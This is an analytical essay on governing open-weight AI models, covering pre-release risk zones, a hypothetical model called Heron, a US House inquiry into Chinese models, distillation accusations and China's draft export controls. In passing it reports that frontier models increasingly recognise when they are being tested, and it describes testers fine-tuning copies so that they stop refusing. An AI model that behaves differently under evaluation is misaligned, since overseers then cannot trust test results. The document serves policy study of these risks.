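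Capability determines which models need thorough tests, but Tse and colleagues would set the threshold lower for open models, because more people can misuse them and nobody can monitor every user. An open model could therefore need thorough tests when an equally capable closed model doesn't. That seems justified if the open model's safeguards are easy to remove, but it means a rule based on capability can still burden open developers more.

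Tse and colleagues sort the results into three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights because the risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards. In the yellow zone, the developer may offer the model through a service, give access to vetted researchers or widen access in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release until a new evaluation.

*Beyond the Binary* describes two intermediate forms of access. Credentialed researchers could download the weights under security rules, much as they get medical data from the UK Biobank. Others could work with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can experiment without obtaining the weights.

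Tse and colleagues leave most decisions to the developer, whereas Özcan and colleagues want public AI safety institutes to take the lead on thresholds and test methods. National security agencies and specialists in fields such as biosecurity would help the institutes.

Public institutes have a better claim to do this testing than developers, because a developer that wants to publish has a reason to judge its own model generously. OpenAI evaluated GPT-OSS in 2025 by fine-tuning it to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel say this approach seems sensible, but object that OpenAI used its own framework without outside oversight.

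All of this has to happen before publication, because the developer can act on a yellow or red classification only while it still controls the weights. If testers find afterwards that a model belongs in the red zone, they can only warn people and ask hosting platforms to remove copies.

### A hypothetical model

Suppose a Dutch company trains a model called Heron and wants to publish its weights. Heron is nearly as good as the best closed models at finding flaws in software, but mediocre at biology. Its skill with software is enough to require the full tests.

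Heron completes 5 of 100 simulated cyberattacks with its safeguards in place. When testers fine-tune a copy to stop refusing, it completes 60. The best model already available for download completes 35 after the same fine-tuning, so releasing Heron's weights would add to what attackers can already do. In biology, the altered copy adds nothing to what existing models can do. Heron is therefore rated green for biology and yellow for cyberattacks, and the stricter rating applies overall.

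The company keeps the weights and widens access in stages, along the lines Thinking Machines suggests. Security teams use Heron first, so they can fix the flaws it finds. Vetted defenders then fine-tune it on the company's servers, and later the public gets access through a monitored service.

After some months the testers return. Defenders have repaired many of the flaws, and a rival's downloadable model now completes 55 of the attacks. Heron would now add little to the existing risk, so it moves to the green zone and the company publishes it. If the altered copy had been able to shut down a power grid without help, Heron would have moved to the red zone and the company would have kept the weights private.

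It is troubling that Heron became acceptable partly because a rival had published a dangerous model. Comparing new models with existing ones lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else. Tse and colleagues also recognise that small increases in risk can add up even when each release looks acceptable, and they ask developers to review the cumulative trend.

Z.ai has already used a process like Heron's. It gave vetted security partners early access to GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

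### What the tests can miss

A model can pass its tests and still become dangerous if someone later fine-tunes it in a way the testers did not try. Fine-tuning the model during testing reduces this risk. Thinking Machines had four outside organisations examine its model Inkling before release. It also trained versions of Inkling that complied with harmful requests, and tested those versions for dangerous capabilities.

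But an attacker may have better data, more money or a technique that nobody knew at the time of the test. Tse and colleagues also say that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to trust. Because tests can therefore only estimate the risk, Tse and colleagues want a wider margin of safety for open models. They also want developers to repeat tests after significant changes to a model, though this doesn't cover changes that other people make to a published copy.

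AI Frontiers' guest essay draws the opposite conclusion from the uncertainty, that governments should not restrict open models without strong evidence of harm. In August 2025, when it was published, the essay could still claim that the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages, but that is no longer true of cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, in every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. It is still reasonable to demand evidence, but pre-release tests are one of the few ways to get it without waiting for an attack.

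### Developers who do not take part

Sacks also objects that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules" (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). If the United States required tests and a Chinese company published an equally capable model without them, American developers would wait while attackers downloaded the Chinese one. There is some precedent for this, since Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of GPT-OSS without presenting comparable evaluations.

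Anthropic concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to agree. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it would also serve China's interests. Z.ai's conduct suggests that some Chinese developers would accept tests, but Z.ai acted voluntarily, and others may not do the same.

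National tests would still be useful while the strongest models come from countries that require them. They could delay the spread of a dangerous capability until a foreign developer caught up, which would give defenders time to prepare. The tests would be less useful if foreign developers were closer behind.

### Models too dangerous to publish

A stricter view is that developers should not publish the weights of the most capable models at all. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, made an influential early version of this argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They argued that some models might soon be too dangerous to open-source, at least at first, and looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness.

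Özcan and colleagues now hold a conditional version of this view: if a model cannot be released safely, "it must not be released at all". The red zone has much the same effect, though it allows a later evaluation. A blanket version would keep every open model less capable than the best closed models, whatever the tests found. According to AI Frontiers, some researchers favour enforcing such a gap, and OpenAI and Meta were moving towards it in practice in 2025. OpenAI approved GPT-OSS partly because it was weaker than its closed models, and Meta cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason it might withhold its best models.

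The blanket version conflicts with the principle that capability should matter more than openness. It would also leave everyone dependent on a few companies for the best AI, which the AI Frontiers essay calls "digital feudalism". The conditional version could create the same dependence if every new frontier model failed its tests. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the world might then go without some models, and say this may be the safest course.

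Thinking Machines expects some models that are too risky to publish today to become safer to release as defences improve. That is plausible for cyberattacks, since defenders can repair software before a model's weights are published. In biology, Amodei expects defences to take years, so the weights might have to stay private for much longer.

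## The case for judging models by the country they come from

Many American politicians argue that democracies should promote their own open-weight models and limit the use of models made under authoritarian governments. Anthropic and the signatories of the industry letter disagree about testing, but neither would restrict a published model simply because a Chinese company made it.

The argument depends on who can give a developer orders. A Chinese company must obey the Chinese government, which can decide what a model may say about politics and whether the company may publish the next version. The government might also order the company to build in behaviour that customers would not notice. A safety test can show what a model does under test conditions, but not what orders its developer has received or will receive. On this view, a buyer should consider the country of origin as well as the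 test results.

### The House inquiry

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report with a classified annex. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wrote it.

The committees began in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and added the food delivery company DoorDash in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff. The committees also received classified briefings, consulted leading AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics. Outsiders therefore cannot check some of this evidence. Leading American AI developers also compete with the Chinese models under investigation.

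The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the results of the inquiry into the models' origin, data and training, and into whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. In an earlier letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), the chairmen acknowledged that Chinese models offer lower costs, greater customisation and less reliance on a few closed providers.

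The committees reached five findings:

- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track.
- Companies choose these models for their price, adaptability and near-frontier performance, and the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative.
- Much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply the training data.
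- China deliberately uses open weights to make other countries dependent, and has begun to make money from that dependence.
- The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how they behave and how secure they are.

The chairmen's 12 recommendations fall into five groups: build an American alternative, find out which models are running, share information about threats and strengthen defences, penalise illicit extraction, and set lasting rules with allies. The recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Airbnb could still use a Chinese model to answer its guests. The chairmen also propose an "AI bill of materials", so that buyers would know which models a product contains.

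The ban on federal use has had support from both parties. In 2025, MeriTalk reported that Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi had introduced a bill to stop agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to foreign adversaries.

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, predicts that companies and utilities will keep ignoring security to save money (Smalley 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). If he is right, publicising the risks will achieve little without rules.

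### What the committees documented and what they inferred

The evidence from the three companies is the strongest part of the inquiry. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures would be a poor measure of how much they use the models.

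The committees call the companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", and three companies are too few to show how common the practice is. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the broader figure behind the first finding: Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading repository over the preceding year. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because a company may serve millions of customers from a single download or delete a model after testing it.

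For the second finding, the committees cite a ranking in which the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The ranking may already be out of date, because Amazon published Ergo eleven days after the committees' report, and in Raschka's comparison Ergo was only 14 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chinese models may still be cheaper for the same work.

The finding about strategy goes further beyond the evidence. China's State Council wants the country's open-source AI to have "international influence", and scholars at a state academy have written about pairing cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". These documents show that some people in the Chinese state want foreign customers to become dependent, but not that Alibaba or Moonshot publishes weights mainly for that reason, since both also gain commercially. The chairmen say China has begun to profit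 from dependence, and cite new licences that require some large customers to negotiate separate agreements, but American companies have used restrictive licences too.

The committees also found a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility that required DeepSeek's technology, and a separate military project that sought models from four Chinese developers. They note that major American companies use some of the same model families. These military projects are good evidence that China's military finds the models useful, but they do not show that Airbnb's copy is unsafe.

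### The comparison with Huawei and DJI

The chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen also cite DJI, whose cheap drones had become common among police departments, farmers and power companies by the time the government restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025.

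They think the problem will be worse with AI. An inspector can find a radio on a tower, but a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into a product without saying where it came from.

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) accepts part of the comparison with Huawei. Congress first provided $1.9 billion to replace the network equipment, approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work was still unfinished six years later. But nobody has publicly confirmed that a state used a Huawei backdoor for espionage. Sharma argues that Huawei's power came from being the supplier everyone had to return to.

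Customers keep the weights they download, so Sharma thinks their dependence on a model's maker comes from needing the next release and from the chips, cloud services and trained engineers that build up around the model. In August 2025, for example, DeepSeek released a model in a data format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. By 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on the day it came out.

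For now, Sharma considers the dependence shallow, and DoorDash's evidence supports this. The company said replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. Rural carriers could not replace Huawei's equipment that quickly. The committees would have much stronger grounds for concern if most uses became as hard to switch as DoorDash's embedded model.

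Sharma concludes that restrictions alone will not win over countries choosing an AI supplier. The United States would have to offer good open models with affordable computing power and financing, on terms those countries can accept.

### Promoting American open models

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading open models "founded on American values". It encouraged developers to publish their models' weights but left the decision to each developer.

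OpenAI published GPT-OSS about two weeks later and said it had designed the models to fit the administration's priorities. OpenAI hoped they would give "swing states" a reason to build on "democratic AI and not autocratic AI". It argued that the country with the most widely adopted models shapes the standards others follow, and said its models would be based on openness, intellectual freedom and broad access.

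Broad access disperses power, but Kimi K3 also offers it to most users. An American model may well do better on intellectual freedom, which concerns the political content of answers, and testers can check whether it does. OpenAI says much less about public accountability. OpenAI, a private company, decided what GPT-OSS would refuse to do, and voters in the swing states had no say. It also describes the project as building AI on "US-led rails", so by "democratic" it partly means American.

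The promotional effort continued in Congress in September 2026, when legislators advanced a bill to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, offers a more specific plan. They think developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are one-offs that developers can't plan around. The leading American companies do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. Those companies also want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so they can work together on security threats.

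Under the Manhattan Institute's proposal, companies that accept the antitrust protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. Hosting companies would then compete to offer the models, which should push prices down towards the cost of computing.

This would combine promotion with testing, which the other promotional efforts largely omit. It could still disappoint customers who need a fixed release schedule, because a model that failed its evaluation would presumably stay private. A company could also refuse the trade if it valued its secrets more than the right to cooperate. Publishing an older model's weights would let competitors study and copy it without fake accounts, which is the kind of loss the companies want help preventing.

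### The distillation dispute

The committees' third finding draws on accusations American officials had made for months. In April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum on what it called adversarial distillation. Michael Kratsios wrote that Chinese campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection, as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

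In July, Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, using a platform that let it switch quickly between ways of accessing American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. But Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

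Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a more detailed accusation in September. They say in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness.

They describe how the companies got access. Developers bought it through resellers known as "transfer stations", which helped them avoid the American companies' geographic restrictions. Teams also shared premium subscriptions. If a provider blocked one route, software switched to another. MiniMax also tried to make Anthropic's coding tool act as if it were a MiniMax product.

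The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development, which is a stronger claim than saying the companies broke some providers' terms of use. The public evidence for the stronger claim is thin. The entry on Moonshot lists the American models Moonshot allegedly used and the skills it wanted, but includes no account records or estimate of how much of K3's ability came from those models.

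The lists also contain oddities. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but those models came out in August and September 2025. The Moonshot list includes one of the GPT-OSS models, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These problems make it harder to accept the details on trust, but they do not refute the main accusation, which may rest on secret evidence.

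China's government denies the accusation. Its Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* that the United States had no evidence and was ignoring how soon Chinese models follow American ones. The timing argument has some force because Moonshot announced K3 only about two weeks after Fable 5 came back online. But the agencies say Moonshot used American models to improve fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which come late in training and can take less time than the earlier stages.

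The ministry also said that many American companies distill Chinese models, but did not name any. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American campaign as a new round of technology controls, driven by unease about China's progress. Even if that is their motive, American officials could still be right about the fake accounts.

The industry letter distinguishes ordinary distillation from unlawful extraction because both use the same training method. A developer may train a small, cheap model on the answers of a large one that it owns or has permission to copy. A broad rule against training on another model's answers would apply to that developer as well as to one that used fraudulent accounts. Kratsios made a similar distinction that week, calling legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and objecting to large-scale, covert copying.

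Deception and breach of terms are acts of individual companies, whatever their country. If the agencies are right, their evidence supports penalties for the six companies they name. An American company that used fake accounts would deserve similar treatment. The evidence gives much weaker support for restricting a Chinese developer that did not copy anyone.

Restricting distillation and chip supplies may slow the Chinese companies more than restricting their customers would. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This suggests Moonshot's progress depends heavily on chips, whatever it learned from Claude.

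### What a rule based on origin could achieve

The common worry that Chinese AI sends Americans' data to China is a good reason to avoid a Chinese company's own app for confidential work, but a downloaded model can run without sending data to its maker. The committees accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces this risk.

Country of origin is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. In July, British and American government testers found K3 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than other frontier models. In September, the US standards agency NIST judged a model from Z.ai, which the committees call Zhipu, to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. A rule against Chinese models would treat the two alike and would not cover an American model as capable as Z.ai's.

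Restricting American customers would not stop foreign attackers either. The committees describe the breaches of several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026 as an early warning. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Barring DeepSeek from American government offices and power stations, or even banning it throughout the United States, would not have prevented those attacks.

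Supporters can reply that their proposed limits are meant to protect the places where a hidden fault or the loss of a supplier would do the most damage, and that other measures would have to deal with attackers. This seems right, and it makes the case for limits in critical infrastructure much stronger than the case for a general ban.

They also have a good reply to the suggestion that buyers should test each model, which is that a tester can miss a problem by not knowing where to look. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A tester who never mentioned those topics would have missed this. The fault may be accidental, but the models' origin gave a useful clue about what to test. Origin matters less when a test can measure the weakness. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests that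 found Chinese models far easier to hijack than American ones, and a buyer can use such results without considering where a model was made.

By the same reasoning, a foreign ministry might reasonably treat dependence on American AI as a risk after the June order against Fable 5. To justify treating American models better, supporters need to show that the American government is less likely to abuse its power over developers, or that courts and voters will correct it when it does. That is a plausible claim about the two political systems, but the June order, which came without specific reasons, is a poor example of it.

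Any rule based on origin also has to deal with models built on other models. Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model in Cursor, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot and sold it under its own name. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. A government office could therefore have bought what looked like an American model without knowing it contained Chinese weights.

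An AI bill of materials would help by telling buyers about the base model, but someone would still have to decide what the disclosure means. Composer 2 has a Chinese base and an American developer. If the distillation claims are true, some of K3's abilities came from Claude. Regulators could count every derivative of a Chinese model as Chinese, which is simple but ignores any changes from later training. If they exempted heavily retrained models, they would need a way to show that the retraining had removed the behaviour that worried them.

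## China's position: open models under state control

The Chinese government controls what its citizens can read online, yet it encourages companies to publish models that nobody can withdraw once they are released. In his July speech in Shanghai, Xi Jinping said he wanted to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", but also to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability".

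In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that the line about openness is only part of the policy. Chinese planners were already using the phrase "open source and openness" in 2017, before today's language models, and a key regulation on generative AI commits the state to equal emphasis on development and security. In August, Webster thought the government had not yet decided how to balance the two. The Commerce Ministry's Announcement No. 48, issued in October, settles part of that question.

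### Why Beijing encourages publication

The strongest reason is probably that Chinese companies are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that China had 5% of America's computing power, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). In 2025 the four biggest American technology companies invested $350 billion or more in AI, while their Chinese rivals invested less than $40 billion in total.

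Every query to a closed model uses chips that its developer owns or rents. When a developer publishes the weights, hosting companies and customers can supply the chips instead, and the developer can keep more of its own for training the next model. Programmers abroad also improve the model for free. Cheung and Wang therefore see open weights as a way to partly offset American controls on chip exports.

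Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia owes part of its lead to CUDA, the software that programmers use to run models on its chips. A Chinese chipmaker that can download a model can tune its own software to it. Liang thinks CUDA's advantage is eroding quickly, but that production is still a constraint and that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. According to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), the delivery company Meituan released a model in June that has around a trillion weights and that the company trained and runs entirely on Chinese chips. Developers could give chipmakers the weights privately, but if they publish them, no chipmaker has to negotiate a separate contract.

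Another common argument for open weights is self-reliance. At a roundtable that China's Supreme People's Court held in May, Gu Lingyun of Peking University described open weights as "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". Foreign governments reasoned similarly after the June order against Fable 5. The legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei add that the owner of a Chinese closed model could also cut off its service. With downloaded weights, ministries, banks and the army can work offline, even on classified data.

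Self-reliance explains why the Chinese state would want copies of a model's weights, but not why it would want them released to everyone, since it could presumably order a Chinese developer to hand them over.

Influence abroad better explains why the models are published worldwide. China's State Council promised in 2025 to help developing countries strengthen their AI capabilities, and free models are a cheap way to do that. Singapore's national AI programme built a language model for Southeast Asia on Alibaba's Qwen, and Hugging Face hosts more than 100,000 models derived from the Qwen family.

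Zhang expects countries that accept such models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them, and calls this "using technology to carry rules". The quotation helps American critics of Chinese models make their case, but it is one professor's prediction. Downloading Qwen does not oblige a country to adopt Chinese standards, and the country can build its next model on something else.

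Companies had their own commercial reasons to publish their weights, so some of what looks like state strategy began as marketing. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed its policy after DeepSeek released R1. Li Zixuan, a product director at the company, told an interviewer that a company could become famous by publishing its weights and still earn money from its API. He also said that a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market, because customers there "just don't accept your API".

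### Why the risks have not changed its mind

Webster doubts some observers' prediction that Beijing will turn against open weights once dissidents use them to organise. Chinese platforms verify their users' identities and monitor what they post, so the authorities could probably trace anyone who tried to reach a large audience. Developers also build some political limits into the models, and the hardware to run the best ones at full capacity can cost millions of dollars.

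Webster finds it more plausible that cyberattacks on Chinese interests would change the government's mind. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing model weights changes little for now, because most people lack the computing power to threaten China's security and the United States already has stronger models. That reasoning is weaker for small models, and it leaves out attackers who rent computing power by the hour.

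Officials seem worried about cyberattacks. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic's Mythos alarmed Beijing by showing how much AI could help attackers. Mythos also prompted Chinese companies to seek similar models of their own, so the government may soon have to decide whether such a model's weights should be public.

### Chinese companies and scholars who want less openness

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but sold Qwen 3 Max only through its API. In January 2026 Chinese media reported an argument inside Alibaba, where engineers wanted to publish all the weights and managers cared more about API revenue. Cheung and Wang think the dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business.

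Several legal scholars want the state to decide which models companies may publish. Huang Li proposes a "negative list" that would bar a company from publishing a model's weights if someone could use them to work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The weapons criterion resembles the red zone that Tse and colleagues proposed. The vulnerability criterion is much broader and, read literally, would cover many models that are already public, since any good coding model can find some flaws.

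Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a scheme with three tiers at the May roundtable:

- For basic, general-purpose technology, developers would file a notice with the regulator.
- For strategic and frontier technology, they would face export controls and a security assessment.
- For core technology that affects national security, they would in principle not publish at all, or only within strict limits.

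Chen's strictest tier depends on national security, which could cover models that are too valuable or too dangerous to give away. Tse and colleagues would restrict only the dangerous ones.

In late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account belonging to the state broadcaster CCTV, explained tiered control to the public. Officials also raised a harsher option that month at the Commerce Ministry's meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, which was to treat leaking or stealing AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

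### The draft export catalogue

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48 (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*). They proposed additions to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. They also ordered exporters to register certain transfers while the draft was under discussion.

The draft adds 14 technologies to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, and the others concern biomedicine and solar power. Anyone could send comments until 15 November.

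A dispute over Manus, which developed an AI agent in China, may have hastened the controls. The company moved its headquarters to Singapore and in December 2025 agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. The Chinese government blocked the sale in April. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sees the affair as an important push towards the new rules, which would help officials stop companies from moving valuable technology abroad by reorganising.

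The prohibited list includes technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI. It also includes models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and then offered as a service. Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class, are on the restricted list. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) explains that these data rules apply to models of any size.

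For large models in general, the core technology is restricted if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
- it has at least 2 trillion weights, which the draft calls parameters
- it is among the ten most capable models in the world

The tests for computing power and size can give different results, because many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. A common estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of weights the model uses per token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. A hypothetical model with 3 trillion weights that uses 50 billion of them per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is roughly an eighth of the computing limit, but the model would still be restricted because of its size.

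The ranking test can cover a smaller model that performs unusually well. Neither 荣 nor Yuyuan Tantian specifies which ranking officials would use. Rankings differ and change from month to month, so a newly trained model could rank eleventh on one list and in the top ten on another.

None of the three tests measures how dangerous a model is. A large model that is poor at both biology and hacking could be restricted, while a small one that is unusually good at either could pass all three. The draft's entries for malicious code and for AI that finds vulnerabilities partly address this problem. In its published answers to reporters, the ministry doesn't explain how those entries would apply to a general-purpose model that is good at hacking.

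### How a restricted model may leave China

The ministry's answers depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A company transfers the model itself if it installs it on a foreign customer's machines, but not if it only lets foreigners use it over the internet.

| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers it abroad through an API, app, website or online software service | Outside the controls |
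| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | Outside the controls |
| Runs it in the company's own cloud abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Generally needs an ordinary licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry says companies using automatic licences should basically be able to export as soon as they file. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports that future open releases could receive automatic licences and that models already published fall outside the rules.

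The draft therefore restricts open-weight models much less than a ban on deploying powerful models abroad would. It is also less strict than Chen's proposal, because a company could publish a frontier model without the security assessment that Chen wanted. It may even give closed developers a reason to publish. Baidu's closed model ERNIE 5.0 exceeds the size limit, so Baidu would generally need an ordinary licence to install it on a foreign bank's servers. If Baidu first published the weights under an automatic licence, the bank could download them without a further licence.

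### The registration duty

Registration began on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. An exporter must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology to someone abroad or licenses the technology for use there. The duty also applies to foreign takeovers of the technology's owner and to exports that had begun but were not complete. Each exporter decides for itself whether its technology is on the list.

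The exporter tells the ministry who is sending and receiving the technology, which country it is going to, what it is for and roughly how much the deal is worth. These details suit a sale to one customer better than a model that anyone can download. But an open licence also lets people abroad use Chinese technology, and early practice suggests that officials expect companies to register open models before publishing them.

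The ministries do not list a safety test among the registration requirements. Yuyuan Tantian argues that outside researchers and government departments can test a model much more cheaply than a company can train one, and that open weights make such tests easier. This is a reasonable argument for independent testers, but the interim rules let a company register a model that none of them has examined.

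### Kimi K3 and its successors

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so it meets the size test regardless of its rank or training compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, too few to meet that test, but 荣 places it in the global top ten, which would be enough to restrict it. The developers of both models published the weights before the announcement, so the new controls would not apply to those versions.

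Suppose Moonshot trains another model with 3 trillion weights. If it wants to publish them before the final catalogue takes effect, it has to register first. Under the draft rules, it would apply for an automatic licence instead, and once the weights were public, people abroad could download and install them freely. If Moonshot kept the weights private and sold a Brazilian bank a copy to run on the bank's own servers, it would need an ordinary licence, which the government could refuse. The bank could use the same model through Moonshot's API without any licence.

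A model trained on core data, however, would be on the prohibited list, so an exporter could not apply for a licence. The ministry's general promise to make open-source exports easier probably would not help. A Chinese developer that wants to publish its model therefore has a strong reason to keep core data out of the training set.

### Whether the rules are fair and accountable

Officials say the rules do not target any country, and Yuyuan Tantian contrasts them with American controls that sort countries by how much Washington trusts them. That contrast is only partly fair, because the ministry also promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched. A country outside the organisation might reasonably see that as a preference for China's partners.

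Announcement No. 48 has one advantage in public accountability over the White House's August vetting plan, because the Chinese ministries published a draft and took public comments, whereas the White House did not intend to publish its framework. Two lawyers who took part in earlier discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that the AI entries had changed over several months and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. But Chinese voters cannot replace the officials who write the final rules, and nothing obliges those officials to take the public's comments as seriously as the companies'.

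### Releases since October

The registration duty did not stop publication in its first weeks. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, then completed open releases and licensing for use overseas. The report did not name the models. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people abroad were already using DeepSeek, so this was not its first permission to operate internationally.

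Moonshot also published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro while the interim duty was in force. The state newspaper People's Daily praised the release and called the model the largest open model in the world, which would put it well above the draft's size limit and clearly make it a restricted model. The newspaper didn't say whether Moonshot had registered.

The People's Daily article appeared on 21 November, six days after comments closed, and does not mention a final catalogue. This omission is only weak evidence that the ministries had not yet adopted one, because the article was mainly about the success of Chinese models.

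The final text could still change how easily companies can publish. If the ministries required an ordinary licence for new open releases, officials could refuse permission for individual models without formally ending China's support for open source. The ministries could instead keep automatic licences for most models and move a few dangerous capabilities to the prohibited list, which would be closer to Huang's proposal.

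## How much misuse does publishing weights add?

Limits on publishing weights, whether Beijing or Washington imposes them, can prevent only the harm that publication adds. A criminal who hacks into a bank with an open-weight model might have managed just as well with a closed one or with older tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues base a method on this comparison, defining the marginal risk of open models as the increase in risk beyond what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already create.

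The method starts with a specific threat, such as emails that trick people into giving up their passwords. An analyst estimates how much damage the emails do without open models, and how much existing defences such as spam filters prevent. The analyst then looks for evidence that an open model makes the fraud more common or more successful, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions behind the answer. If criminals already write convincing emails, and filters catch them by checking links and senders, a model that writes better ones adds little damage. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had left out part of this analysis.

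The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights is the expected damage if the developer publishes them minus the expected damage if it doesn't. Some damage is expected even without publication, because attackers can misuse closed models and download older open ones. Defenders can also use the new model to prevent attacks, so the marginal risk could be negative. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so researchers rely on tests of what open models can do and on the few incidents in which someone has used them.

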